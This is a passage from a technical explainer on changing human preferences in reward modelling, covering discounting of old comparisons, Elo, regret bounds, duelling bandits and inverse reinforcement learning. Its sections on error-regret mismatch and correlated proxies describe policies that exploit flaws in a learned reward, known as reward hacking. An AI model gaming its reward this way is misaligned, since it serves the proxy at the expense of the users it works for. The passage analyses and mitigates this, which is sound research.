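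In a third dataset, the preferences switched from helpfulness to safety. The researchers chose γ with a formula that uses the date of the switch, so that comparisons from before it had less than 1% of the weight of the newest. A developer would first have to estimate that date from the data.

These experiments show that discounting works when a lasting change affects everyone at once and the latest preference is the target. The researchers defined the preference at the final date as correct and simulated all the drift, so the experiments don't show how often real preference data change in this way.

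### Smoothing over time

Another approach estimates a separate reward for every date. For each date, *Nonparametric Estimation in the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (Bong, Li and colleagues, 2020) weights comparisons by how close they are to that date, using a kernel, such as a bell-shaped curve. It then fits an ordinary Bradley-Terry model to the weighted wins. The kernel's width, or bandwidth, plays the role of the memory h.

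For a date in the middle of the record, the kernel uses comparisons from both before and after it. If the preference is moving steadily, the earlier comparisons err in one direction and the later ones in the other, so the lag cancels. Tian, Shi and colleagues (2023) prove in *A Spectral Approach for the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* that for smooth changes the remaining bias is proportional to h². This doesn't hold at the latest date, where there are no later comparisons to cancel the lag, so a kernel fit has the same problem there as exponential weights. A kernel fit is therefore better suited to reconstructing past preferences than to finding the current one.

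The assumed type of drift affects how much data the methods need. If the total change stays fixed, halving the estimation error takes about 5.7 times as many comparisons under the smoothness assumption of Tian and colleagues. It takes about eight times as many under the weaker assumption of Bong and colleagues, who limit only how fast choice probabilities can change. The steady-drift formula also gives a factor of eight.

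Bong and colleagues choose the bandwidth by leaving out one comparison at a time and predicting it from the rest, so they don't need to know the variation budget. But most omitted comparisons have neighbours on both sides, so the chosen bandwidth may be too wide for the latest date.

In their simulations, 50 items changed in strength over 50 dates, with one comparison of each pair per date. Smoothing misplaced items by 2.29 ranks on average, compared with 3.75 for fitting each date separately. When the choices didn't follow a Bradley-Terry model, the errors were 5.48 with smoothing and 10.70 without. Smoothing does better because it also uses data from neighbouring dates, which is a reason not to discount old data too quickly.

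Sports results allow a test on real changes. Tian and colleagues predicted the winners of basketball games in three NBA seasons, using only earlier games from a ten-season record.

| Method | Games predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| All earlier games weighted equally | 59.3% |
| Kernel, bandwidth 0.1 seasons | 63.0% |
| Kernel, bandwidth 0.5 seasons | 63.4% |
| Kernel, bandwidth 1 season | 63.8% |
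| Kernel, bandwidth 1.5 seasons | 61.7% |
| Elo rating | 63.6% |

Accuracy was highest at an intermediate bandwidth, as expected from the trade-off. Each season has 1,230 games, so differences of less than a percentage point could easily be chance, but the gap of more than four points between the best kernel and equal weighting is much harder to attribute to chance. But basketball teams change their players and coaches, and there is no reason to expect people's preferences about chatbot answers to change at the same speed.

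### Elo ratings

The Elo system, which Arpad Elo developed for chess and which people now also use to rank chatbots, updates two ratings after every game. On the Bradley-Terry scale, the rule for the first player is

new rating = old rating + η × (result − predicted probability of winning),

where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and η sets the size of the update. The second player's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction.

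With a constant η, Elo works much like exponential weighting. Each comparison removes, on average, a fraction 2η × p(1 − p) of the distance between the estimated gap and the true one. For a near-tie with η = 0.02, this fraction is 1%, which gives a memory of about 100 comparisons, or five steps at the 20 comparisons per step of the steady-drift example. For a gap of 2, the memory is about 240 comparisons, because changing the gap has little effect on the expected result of a one-sided contest. Elo's memory also depends on the number of games played rather than the time elapsed, so a player who is away for a year returns with an unchanged rating.

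Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, prove that Elo has low regret even if the Bradley-Terry model is wrong and strengths change over time. They measure regret against the best fixed ratings chosen in hindsight, so low regret doesn't guarantee that Elo tracks the changes. In the running example, the best fixed gap is the static fit's 0.63, so an estimate can have no regret while predicting no better than the static fit. Their proof also shrinks η as games accumulate, so the memory keeps growing. If the distribution of games and results is fixed, the ratings then converge to the static fit.

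Their data are more useful for deciding how much history to discard. They rejected the Bradley-Terry model on all eight datasets they tested, including chess, tennis and Chatbot Arena. Pooling choices across dates may have contributed to these rejections. Yet Elo often predicted results better than more flexible models that could represent the departures from Bradley-Terry.

The amount of data affected which method predicted best. In the video game StarCraft, with about 39 games per player, Elo's average log loss was 0.571, compared with 0.675 for a model that estimated a separate win rate for every pair of players. In the card game Hearthstone, with more than 4,600 games per deck, a more flexible version of Elo did slightly better than ordinary Elo (0.685 against 0.690). On Chatbot Arena, all the methods were within 0.002 of each other, despite about 23,000 votes per model.

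When data are sparse, a simple model with some bias can predict better than a flexible one with a large random error. Discounting old data reduces the effective sample size, so a developer who discounts more heavily may also have to use a simpler reward model.

Tang and colleagues warn that Elo can rank players incorrectly when the choice of opponents is uneven, even with unlimited games and a consistent true order. Better tracking wouldn't fix errors caused by which pairs people compare.

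### When old data improve predictions

Recommender systems once commonly favoured a user's recent activity, according to the blog post *Time effects in recommendations* (2009). The post discusses *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics* (Koren, 2009), which found that this didn't work on Netflix ratings. The study used more than 100 million film ratings by about half a million people over six years. Each person's test ratings came later than their training ratings, so favouring recent data should have helped.

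Koren tried exponential decay at various rates with two kinds of model. One predicted a rating from the user's ratings of similar films, and the other described films and users by a list of hidden factors. Both models' predictions improved as the decay became weaker and were best with no decay.

This wasn't because tastes stayed the same. Models that represented changes over time were more accurate than models that didn't, as the following errors show (in stars, for ratings from one to five).

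| Model | Without changes over time | With changes over time |
|---|---|---|
| Average tendencies of users and films | 0.980 | 0.960 |
| Similar films | 0.900 | 0.889 |
| 200 hidden factors | 0.891 | 0.880 |

These differences are larger than they look. With changes over time, 20 factors were enough to beat the 200-factor model without them.

According to Koren, decay failed because many old preferences persist and old ratings reveal relationships between films. If many people gave the same two films high ratings on the same evening in 2001, that is still evidence that the films are similar, even if those people's tastes have since changed. Each user had only about 200 ratings on average, so discarding any of them lost valuable information. The steady-drift formula also gives a longer best memory when data are scarce, with a hundredfold drop in comparisons per step making it 4.6 times as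 long.

Much of the change was also temporary. Adding a separate effect for each user on each day reduced the error of a model with gradual trends from 0.973 to 0.961, the largest improvement from any component in that comparison. Koren suggests that possible causes include moods, the influence of other ratings given that day, and different family members sharing an account. Exponential weighting would give the latest such episode the most influence, although that episode may be a poor guide to the user's ratings the following week.

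Koren gave all prediction errors equal weight in training, regardless of the rating's age, and put the decay inside the model. To predict a user's rating on a given date, the similar-films model relies most on the user's other ratings from around that date, and it learns for each user how quickly a rating's influence decays with distance in time. An old rating then has little direct influence on predictions about the user today, but still contributes fully to what the model learns about films.

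A reward model could use the same idea. Most people will probably keep preferring correct answers to incorrect ones, while their tastes in length or tone may change. Discounting every old comparison loses evidence about both. A developer could instead let only a few weights vary over time and fit the rest to all the data, although this requires knowing which preferences are likely to change.

Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, also use time without discounting old data. They used recordings of 50 people who rated the behaviour of a game-playing AI agent for five to ten minutes at a time. They suspected that people's standards rose as the agent improved, so they turned the ratings into comparisons only between moments in the same five-second window. This removes any change that raises or lowers all ratings together. It doesn't help if people start to rank the behaviours differently, because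 comparisons from the beginning and end of a session then contradict each other.

The Netflix result is compatible with the experiments by Son and colleagues because the conditions were almost opposite. In their data, everyone's preferences changed in the same direction at the same time and the change lasted, whereas Netflix users changed in different ways at different times. The Netflix data also consisted of star ratings, and some of the benefit of modelling time came from capturing changes in how generously people rated, which would cancel out in pairwise comparisons. A sensible way to choose γ for a particular dataset is to train on the choices up to some date and see which value best predicts the later ones.

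### Seasonal tastes and rare questions

Discounting works poorly when preferences return to an earlier state. Suppose a user prefers detailed answers for the first 26 weeks of every year and brief ones for the other 26, so the reward gap between detailed and brief answers alternates between +2 and −2. A pooled fit over whole years gives a gap of zero. With weekly steps and γ = 0.95, the estimated gap has the wrong sign for about the first nine weeks of each half-year. With γ = 0.8, it has the wrong sign for only about three weeks, but the effective sample is much smaller.

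At the start of each half-year, the most relevant comparisons are more than six months old, but any γ below 1 gives them less weight than the misleading ones made since. The variation budget V doesn't account for the repetition either, since each reversal adds 4 to it even if the pattern is perfectly predictable. With two reversals a year, Son and colleagues' formula gives a recommended memory of only about 2.5 weeks.

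It would be better to give the model the season as an input and pool the same months across years. Koren describes how to add separate effects for seasons or days of the week, but found none that noticeably improved predictions of film ratings. A developer also needs at least two years of data to distinguish a seasonal taste from a single lasting change.

Rare questions cause a different problem. When users ask about tax returns only once a year, the latest comparisons on the topic may be a year old. With weekly steps, these have about 7% of the weight of new ones if γ = 0.95, and about 0.001% if γ = 0.8. In a shared reward model, recent comparisons on other topics would then largely determine the reward for tax answers. Fitting a separate reward to tax questions would avoid this, because multiplying all the weights by the same number leaves the best fit unchanged.

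A sliding window can remove a rare option from the data. Tian and colleagues note that a single week of NBA games may not connect all the teams, even indirectly, so some of them can't be compared. Kernels and exponential weights that never reach zero avoid this, but a connection that depends on one heavily discounted comparison is still very uncertain.

The timing of data collection can make this worse. Suppose a developer collects most comparisons about dangerous requests in one early campaign, then spends a year collecting comparisons about helpfulness. Discounting by date would reduce the influence of the safety data even if nobody's views on safety had changed. One remedy is to use a different memory for each topic. In the steady-drift example, reducing the data on a topic from 20 comparisons per step to one every five steps would increase the memory it needs from five steps to about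 23. The memory would need to be longer still if preferences changed more slowly.

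## The cost of acting on an outdated reward

An outdated reward does harm only when a policy acts on it. Researchers usually measure this harm as regret, the total reward a policy loses over time compared with a benchmark. When preferences change, the same policy can have zero regret against one benchmark and high regret against another.

### Static and dynamic regret

Static regret compares a policy with the best single policy for the whole period. Dynamic regret compares it with whatever is best at each moment. For repeated choices among the same few options, let r_t(a) be the true reward of option a at step t, and let a_t be the option the policy chose. Then

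static regret = max_a Σ r_t(a) − Σ r_t(a_t),

dynamic regret = Σ max_a r_t(a) − Σ r_t(a_t).

Suppose a chatbot answers the user in the running example 1,000 times, always in detail. The user prefers detail by 2 for the first 700 answers and brevity by 2 for the last 300. No single kind of answer would have done better over the whole period, so the static regret is 0. But each of the last 300 answers loses 2 compared with a brief one, so the dynamic regret is 600. If the user kept the new preference for another 400 detailed answers, the static regret would still be 0, but the dynamic regret would rise to 1,400.

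Static regret can also be negative. If a chatbot took 50 answers after the reversal to switch to brief ones, its dynamic regret would be 100 and its static regret would be −500, because it would have done better than every fixed policy. Son and colleagues' bound for their discounted fit covers only the loss at the final date, which is one term of the dynamic regret.

*Achieving Optimal Static and Dynamic Regret Simultaneously in Bandits with Deterministic Losses* (Qian and Wei, 2026) explains that methods designed for low static regret typically keep old data, whereas methods designed for low dynamic regret forget it. A learner may not be able to tell which kind of method it needs, because a stable environment with a few temporary disturbances can look exactly like a changing one. Qian and Wei prove that no method can achieve the best possible rate on both measures if the environment reacts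 to the learner's choices. They also construct a method that does achieve both, provided that all changes are fixed in advance, the learner knows the number of periods, and it observes rewards without noise. Preferences that respond to the chatbot's behaviour don't meet the first condition.

### The variation budget

A guarantee on dynamic regret needs some limit on change. If the best option could be different at every step, with no pattern, past choices would reveal nothing about the next one. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, use a variation budget V and require

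Σ max_a |r_{t+1}(a) − r_t(a)| ≤ V.

Each step uses up as much of the budget as the largest change in any option's reward. If the reward of detailed answers falls from 1 to −1 and that of brief answers rises from −1 to 1, the reversal uses 2. (Measured by the reward gap, as in the discussion of discounting, it would use 4.)

The budget limits the total change but not its timing. A budget of 2 allows a complete reversal in one step, or the same reversal in 200 steps of 0.01. It also allows 20 changes of 0.1 that go back and forth, leaving the preferences where they started.

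Some preference changes count toward the budget without causing any loss. If a user's opinion of two bad answers shifts but a third answer remains the best, a policy that gives the third answer loses nothing. *ANACONDA* (2022) therefore proposes a narrower measure for pairwise choices, which counts only changes in how often the current best option beats the others.

### From reward error to lost reward

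For one-step decisions, the loss is at most twice the largest error in the reward estimate. Suppose every option's estimated reward is within ε of its true reward, and the policy chooses the option with the highest estimate. The estimate can be at most ε too low for the best option and at most ε too high for the chosen one, so the chosen option's true reward is at most 2ε below the best option's.

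The factor of 2 is necessary. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) gives an example with two actions whose true rewards are 2ε and 0, and whose estimated rewards are both ε. Each estimate is off by ε, but a policy that breaks the tie by choosing the worse action loses 2ε. In a task with H steps, reward errors can add up to a loss of 2Hε.

Now suppose the policy always acts on the exact reward from L steps ago. Its error at any moment is at most the total change over the last L steps, and its loss is at most twice that. When we add up the losses over time, each change counts for at most L steps, until the policy catches up with it. The dynamic regret is therefore at most

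2LV.

With L = 50 and V = 2, this limit is 200. The chatbot that switched to brief answers after 50 steps lost only 100, because the first half of the user's change just removed the old preference for detail. If the user had been indifferent at first, the same amount of change would have produced a gap of 4 and a loss of 200.

If nobody updates a policy, its total loss can keep growing even after a single change in preferences. After an early change of size V, the policy can lose up to 2V at every later step, or about 2VT over T steps. In the running example, a policy trained on the static fit without a penalty loses 2 per answer for as long as the user prefers brevity.

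### How often to refit

In practice, nobody knows the exact reward from L steps ago. A developer might refit the reward every D steps, using only the choices from the last D steps. The data behind the current policy are then never more than 2D steps old, so by the argument above, drift costs at most 4DV. Random error in an estimate from D steps of data is of order 1/√D, which costs an amount of order T/√D over T steps. Leaving out constant factors, the total is

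DV + T/√D.

The two terms are equal when D = (T/V)^(2/3), and each is then V^(1/3) × T^(2/3). The table shows the losses for T = 10,000 and V = 10.

| Steps between refits | Cost of drift | Cost of random error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 3,162 | 3,262 |
| 63 | 630 | 1,260 | 1,890 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 316 | 10,316 |

The developer should therefore refit roughly every 100 steps and expect a loss of order 1,000. The exact minimum is at 63 steps, but the total loss there is only about 5% lower. The formula for the best memory under steady drift also gives (T/V)^(2/3), or 100 steps, when there is one comparison per step, the options are nearly tied, and the gap moves by V/T at each step.

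Besbes and colleagues prove a bound of this form for bandit problems, which are harder because the learner sees a noisy reward only for the option it chose. The learner therefore has to try options that look worse in case they have improved. Their algorithm restarts after each block of steps, and with K options its regret is of order (K log K × V)^(1/3) × T^(2/3).

No algorithm can do much better. To prove this, Besbes and colleagues divide the period into blocks and make one randomly chosen option slightly better in each. With T = 10,000 and V = 10, there could be 100 blocks of 100 steps, with an advantage of 0.1 for the better option. If there are two options and the learner tries each 50 times in a block, the difference between their average rewards has a standard error of up to 0.1, which is as large as the advantage, so the block ends by the time the learner has a reasonable idea which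 option is better. Guessing would lose 500 in total, and the proof shows that every algorithm's worst-case regret is at least of order (KV)^(1/3) × T^(2/3).

A learner that keeps up to date therefore does worst when preferences change in many small steps, whereas a policy that never changes does worst with one early jump. If the same total change of 10 came as ten jumps of size 1, the learner could notice each one quickly. The best rate for S stable periods is √(SKT), which is about 470 for 11 periods and two options, compared with about 1,260 for (KV)^(1/3) × T^(2/3).

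These rates describe how regret grows, but they leave out constants that can be large. With rewards between 0 and 1, two options, T = 10,000 and V = 10, Besbes and colleagues' explicit bound is about 5,200. Choosing at random would lose at most 5,000, so at this length the bound doesn't guarantee that the algorithm does better than chance. With a million steps and the same budget, the bound is about 111,000, while random choice could lose 500,000. In simulations with a fixed budget of 3, the algorithm's regret grew roughly as T^0.70, close to the predicted T^(2/3).

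If the budget grows in proportion to T, so does the regret. When a user's tastes keep changing at the same rate, the regret per answer stays constant, however much data the developer collects.

A chatbot has a different set of possible answers for every prompt, so no single answer is best even within a block. *Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Linear Bandits via Misspecification Reductions* (Hu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) extends the T^(2/3) rate to such cases when rewards are weighted sums of features. Within each block, it treats the changing reward as a fixed reward with a wrong model, as a static fit does, and bounds the error by the amount of drift in the block. Earlier methods for changing sets of options had guarantees of order V^(1/4) × T^(3/4), which is about 1,800 in the example, compared with 1,000 at the newer rate.

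All these refitting rules use V, which a developer seldom knows. Hu and colleagues describe using a second algorithm to learn by trial which refitting interval works best. In earlier work, this added a loss of order T^(3/4), or another 1,000 in the example.

### Learning from comparisons alone

Users more often choose between two answers than give a numerical reward. In a duelling bandit problem, the learner shows two options at each step and sees only which one wins. The simplest benchmark is a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other at least half the time. An option's gap is the Condorcet winner's chance of beating it, minus ½. A step's regret is the average gap of the two options shown.

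*Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits* (Saha and Gupta, 2021) shows that comparisons can achieve the same rates as numerical rewards. These rates are √(SKT) for S stable periods and (KV)^(1/3) × T^(2/3) for a variation budget V, which limits changes in choice probabilities rather than in rewards. The method runs two copies of a bandit algorithm. Each copy picks one of the two options to compare and is rewarded when its option wins. At every step, each option receives a small share of the total weight, so an option that has done badly for a long time can recover quickly if tastes change.

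In the paper's simulations, an older algorithm with a guarantee only for static regret had almost as little dynamic regret as the new one. Worst-case guarantees can exaggerate the practical difference between methods, at least when preferences drift at random rather than in the most damaging way.

The problem is harder when the benchmark is the Borda winner, the option with the highest Borda score. *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits Under a Weighted Borda Criterion* (Suk and Agarwal, 2024) gives the best possible rates for this benchmark. The table compares them with the rates for a Condorcet winner, again without constants or logarithmic factors. The numbers are for K = 4, T = 10,000, S = 10 and V = 10.

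| Benchmark | Fixed preferences | S stable periods | Variation budget V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condorcet winner | √(KT) = 200 | √(SKT) = 632 | (KV)^(1/3) T^(2/3) = 1,587 |
| Borda winner | K^(1/3) T^(2/3) = 737 | (SK)^(1/3) T^(2/3) = 1,587 | (KV)^(1/4) T^(3/4) + K^(1/3) T^(2/3) = 3,252 |

The rows are in different units because the Borda benchmark measures regret in Borda scores, but the growth rates are comparable. Borda regret grows faster because the learner has to keep comparing options with bad ones. In the four-answer example, a learner that stopped showing D, the worst answer, could not have discovered that B was the Borda winner.

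The exponent follows from a short calculation. Suppose the learner spends n steps on random pairs, with a fixed loss per step, and then shows the apparent winner. Its estimates of the Borda scores have an error of order √(K/n), so the total loss is about n + T√(K/n). This is smallest when n is of order K^(1/3) × T^(2/3), and the minimum loss is of the same order. A learner that wants the Condorcet winner can drop options as soon as they look bad, so it loses much less while exploring.

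Because preferences drift, the learner must repeat this high-regret exploration. If it restarts every D steps, its regret for a fixed number of options is of order DV + T/D^(1/3), which is smallest when D is about (T/V)^(3/4). For T = 10,000 and V = 10, this is 178 steps, compared with 100 for the Condorcet winner. A developer who wants to follow the Borda winner should therefore restart less often than one who wants to follow the Condorcet winner.

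The learner can sometimes, but not always, adapt without knowing how often preferences change. In *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?*, Suk and Agarwal (2023) count a shift only once every option has been clearly bad at some point since the last counted shift. They give an example with three options where no shift counts, yet every learner can lose at least T/8 over T rounds.

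In the example, a coin toss at each step decides between two sets of preferences. Under one, answer 1 always beats answer 3, and both are nearly tied with answer 2. Under the other, answer 3 always beats answer 1. Answer 2 is safe because it is never far from the best. But over many tosses, each answer in any pair wins half the time. The learner would see the same even split whichever answer was safe, so it can't tell which one is.

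Suk and Agarwal prove that adaptation is possible if the options have a clear order at each moment and the preferences between them meet two conditions. An option's advantage over a rival further down the order must be at least as large as its advantage over a nearer one, and no larger than the sum of the advantages at the steps between them. A Bradley-Terry model at each date satisfies both conditions, and it rules out the example because two near-ties can't add up to a certain win. They later show that a learner can adapt to changes in the Borda winner without either condition, though at the slower rate.

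### Correcting an agent after it acts

An AI agent that remembers one user's preferences can learn directly from its mistakes. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that brings a user Coke because its memory lists Coke as the favourite drink, although the user now prefers Sprite. The paper calls such an agent "confidently wrong". The agent has no reason to ask which drink the user wants, because its memory already lists one.

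If preferences switch even once, an agent that never receives feedback after acting can provably make a number of mistakes proportional to T, the number of tasks. If the switch comes halfway through 10,000 tasks, the agent can make 5,000 mistakes. An agent that updates its memory after the first mistake following each switch makes at most about one mistake per switch, so ten switches lead to at most about ten mistakes, however many tasks there are.

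This is far fewer than the √(SKT) rate for bandits, which gives about 450 for ten periods and two options. The difference comes from the quality of the feedback. Liang and colleagues assume that a single correction reveals the right action and that the agent applies it correctly. Hearing a user say "I now like Sprite most" provides much more information than seeing one noisy choice between two drinks. If corrections were sometimes mistaken, or applied only to the day they were given, an agent that obeyed each one immediately would make more errors.

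The proof also assumes that the agent asks questions only when its memory leaves it unsure. An agent could instead check an established preference every D tasks. With S switches over T tasks and truthful answers, it would ask T/D questions and make at most SD mistakes. For ten switches in 10,000 tasks, checking every 32 tasks would mean about 310 questions and at most 320 mistakes. Feedback after acting takes less effort from the user, who needs to speak up only when something goes wrong.

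A deployed chatbot trained with a static reward model is like the agent without feedback. Users may complain or rephrase their requests, but its policy doesn't change until the developer collects new data and retrains it.

### Small average error, large regret

The limit of 2ε depends on the largest error for any option, but fitting a reward keeps errors small on average. Policy training favors answers with a high estimated reward, and an estimate can be high because the answer is good or because the estimate is wrong.

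Suppose the reference model gives an unusually long answer once in 1,000 times. The user once loved these answers but now dislikes them, so their true reward is −5, while the estimate is still +5. All other answers have a true and estimated reward of 0. The estimate's average error over the reference model's answers is only 0.01, but a policy that simply maximises the estimate would always give the long answer and get a true reward of −5 each time.

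*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) calls this an error-regret mismatch. The paper proves that a low enough average error guarantees low regret, but that for any fixed level of error, regret can still be high under some realistic data distributions. The example shows why the average error must be so low. If the rarest answer has probability q, its error can be as large as the average error divided by q, and for a language model q is often extremely small.

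Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured the link between error and regret in language models. They trained ten reward models on the same kind of data with different shares of the labels flipped, then treated each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect estimates of it. They compared each estimate's accuracy on test pairs with how much a policy trained on it improved under the true reward.

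The rank correlation was 0.75 when the policy picked the best of several sampled answers, and 0.61 when reinforcement learning changed the policy itself. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak. These correlations are moderate by most standards, but reward models with similar accuracy did produce policies of quite different quality. The reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty, which probably made the relationship weaker than in ordinary training.

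Accuracy on the best answers mattered more under reinforcement learning, because a strongly optimised policy gives those answers. When preferences drift, comparisons held out at random also reflect outdated preferences, as already seen with cross-validation.

### What a penalty for leaving the reference model can do

A KL penalty keeps rare answers rare unless their estimated reward is very high. In the example with the long answers, a penalty weight of τ = 2 would raise their share from 0.1% to only 1.2%, with an average loss of 0.06. With τ = 1, the share would be 13% and the loss 0.65. With τ = 0.1, the policy would give almost only long answers.

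The penalty can also help when the outdated preference is common. Suppose the user in the running example also steadily prefers correct answers, with a gap of 2. The developer compares only answers that differ in one respect, so the static fit has a gap of 2 for correctness and 0.63 for detail. The current gap for detail is −2. Half of the reference model's answers are correct and, independently, half are detailed.

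| Penalty weight τ | Correct answers | Detailed answers | Gain in current reward over the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73% | 58% | 0.31 |
| 1 | 88% | 65% | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 98% | 78% | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 100% | 99.8% | 0.00 |

With a moderate penalty, the policy becomes much more correct and only slightly more detailed, because the fitted preference for correctness is stronger. As the penalty weakens, correctness can't improve much further, but the policy keeps adding detail that the user no longer wants. At τ = 0.1, the loss from added detail cancels the gain from correctness, leaving the user no better off than before training. The best possible gain is 2, from answers that are always correct and brief, so the penalty limits the harm but doesn't achieve most of that gain.

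Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a general guarantee of this kind. They assume that the fitted and true rewards have a positive correlation r over the reference model's behaviour. For one-step decisions, the argument is short. Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference model. The fitted reward then equals r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward. A new policy can raise the average of this remainder by at most √χ², where χ² is the chi-squared divergence, another measure of how far the policy has moved from the reference model. Therefore

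gain in true reward ≥ [gain in fitted reward − √(1 − r²) × √χ²] / r.

In the table's example, r is 0.46. At τ = 1 the formula guarantees a gain of 0.19 in the original units, while the actual gain is 0.46. At τ = 0.5 it doesn't guarantee any gain. A developer can't calculate r without knowing current preferences, but could estimate it from a small set of recent comparisons.

Laidlaw and colleagues recommend penalising the chi-squared divergence instead of the KL divergence. For tasks with several steps, they apply the penalty to the situations a policy reaches as well as to its actions. They tested this in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood glucose regulation, and in RLHF. In all four, optimising the imperfect reward without a penalty lowered the true reward below that of the starting policy, and the chi-squared penalty prevented this. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating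 Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same definition, in which a weaker correlation requires a stronger penalty.

Another approach is to make the reward model itself cautious. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that policies trained on an ordinary reward model did much better with a KL penalty than without one. When the reward model was trained to give low estimates where it might be too optimistic, the penalty made the results slightly worse. This caution targets answers unlike those in the training data. It may not help with drift, because thousands of consistent comparisons can support an outdated preference.

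No penalty can make training useful if the fitted reward is negatively correlated with the current one. In the running example, the correlation is −1 when the user cares only about detail. Any training on the fitted reward then makes the answers worse, and the best τ is so large that the policy stays where it started.

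## Inferring a reward from a demonstrator who is changing

When people compare options, a developer decides which options they see. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses sequences of actions as data, and each action helps determine which situation the person faces next. When a person's goals change, they therefore act differently in the same situation and also end up in different situations.

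In each state s, the static fit tries to match the average policy

π̄(a|s) = Σ w_t d_t(s) π_t(a|s) / Σ w_t d_t(s),

where w_t is the share of trips made at date t, d_t(s) is the average number of visits to s per trip at that date, and π_t(a|s) is the probability of action a at that date. In any given state, the dates when the person went there most often count the most. If the reward can give every action in every state its own value, some fixed reward reproduces the average policy exactly, as long as every action has some probability. A good fit is therefore no evidence that the person stayed the same.

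### Two goals and a switch halfway

Suppose five rooms lie in a row, with a café in room 1 and a library in room 5. A person starts each trip in room 3 and moves one room at a time until they reach either end. They want the café for the first half of the trips and the library for the second half. Each step goes towards the current goal with probability 0.9.

A common variant of Boltzmann rationality, called maximum entropy, produces exactly this behaviour. It makes the probability of a trip proportional to exp(total reward). Here each step reduces the total reward by 1.20, and reaching the current goal adds 4.39 more than reaching the other end.

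| Room | Share of visits from the first half | Steps towards the café, first half | Steps towards the café, second half | Average policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (next to the café) | 90% | 90% | 10% | 82% |
| 3 (middle) | 50% | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| 4 (next to the library) | 10% | 90% | 10% | 18% |

The average policy heads for whichever end is nearer, like someone who values both. The static fit keeps the step cost of 1.20 and gives the café and the library equal value. It predicts the exact frequency of every possible trip in the whole record, so no amount of undated data could reveal the switch. With dates, the switch is obvious, because 99% of trips in the first half end at the café and 99% in the second half end at the library.

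Other observers would misread the same record differently. Someone who saw only the first step of each trip would find an even split and might conclude that the person didn't care where they went. Someone who assumed a single destination and a fixed probability of stepping towards it would estimate that probability at 50% and conclude that the person was wandering at random. This observer could notice the mistake by counting steps, since the recorded trips average 2.4 steps, while random wandering would average 4.

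A powered wheelchair that started in room 2 and followed the static reward would usually take the person to the café, although they now want the library. Most of the evidence about room 2 comes from the months when they liked the café, and they now visit room 2 too rarely to correct the estimate.

If the switch came after 70% of the trips instead, the fitted value of the café would be 0.82 higher than the library's, while the true difference averaged over time would be 1.76. Each trip is in effect a choice between two destinations, so the fit again averages probabilities rather than rewards.

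### Changed goals, new tastes and new skills

A person who goes to the café for months and then to the library may have changed in at least three ways. Their reward may have changed, for instance because they gave up coffee. They may have been learning what they like, if they had never tried the library before. Or they may have been learning how to get what they like, if they always wanted a quiet place to read and only recently discovered that the library was quieter.

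When the person is learning how to reach a goal, there is one true reward throughout, and only their beliefs about the world change. The same holds when they are learning what they like, provided that experience reveals a liking that was already there. If repeated visits create the liking, as with an acquired taste, the reward itself changes. Each date then has its own true reward, and calling one of them "the" true reward requires a further choice.

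One way to tell learning from a change in preferences is to ask whether the person would have acted at the start as they do now if they had already had all their later information. If so, they were learning, and averaging over time is hard to defend because it mixes what they know now with their earlier mistakes.

Whether a reward counts as changing also depends on what the state includes. A mouse that looks for water only when it is thirsty has a fixed reward if the state includes thirst. If an observer can't measure thirst, then thirst is hidden context, and the mouse's reward seems to keep changing.

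### Demonstrators who are still learning

In *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, Giles and Chan (2020) simulated demonstrators that had a fixed reward but had to learn how to act. Each demonstrator estimated the value of every action in every state, starting from zero. It chose actions by the Boltzmann rule and updated its estimates after each trip. For each reward on a short list of candidates, the observer calculated what the demonstrator's estimates would have been at each point and how probable its actions were given those estimates.

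The simplest example has two actions. One gives an apple and the other a banana, but with probability ε the fruits are swapped. Suppose a liked fruit is worth 1 and a disliked one −1, with β = 1. A learner who tries an action and gets an apple will repeat it 73% of the time if they like apples and 27% of the time if they don't, so their next choice is evidence of their preference whatever ε is. An expert's choices become less informative as ε rises, and at ε = 0.5 they carry no information about preference, because both actions give the same mix of fruit.

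Giles and Chan built a second environment in which four rewards lead to the same expert behaviour, so an observer watching the expert learned nothing about which reward was true. When the observer watched a learner at β = 5 instead, it became practically certain of the true reward within 500 trips.

The third environment was a five-by-five grid with a hole, two places that gave rewards, and 25 candidate rewards. The learner could be more informative than the expert when demonstrators were noisy (β = 2), but the expert was more informative when they were more consistent (β = 10). In small random environments, a learner's trips each revealed less than an expert's but revealed more in total. Giles and Chan explain that an expert repeatedly shows what a nearly optimal trip looks like, which is very informative. A learner reacts to many different experiences, including bad ones that an expert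 would avoid.

These advantages depend on the observer modelling the demonstrator as someone still learning. On the grid, an observer who assumed the learner was an expert gave the true reward a probability barely above its prior of 4%, even after 181 trips. An observer who assumed an expert was a learner did about as badly. Inference was worst on the earliest trips and improved as the learner's behaviour approached an expert's. This supports the common practice of letting people rehearse before recording them, and suggests that discounting early data would help here too.

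Early data can also get too much weight because beginners take more steps to reach their goal. If the person in the corridor always wanted the library but stepped towards it only 60% of the time in the first half of the trips, those trips would average 3.8 steps, compared with 2.4 for later trips. The first half would then supply 61% of the recorded actions.

The observer didn't need to know the learning rule exactly. The learners differed in a setting λ between 0 and 1, which controls how much they rely on the rewards that followed an action rather than on their existing estimates. When the true λ was 0.5, observers who assumed any λ from 0 to 0.8 still gave the true reward a probability of at least 20%.

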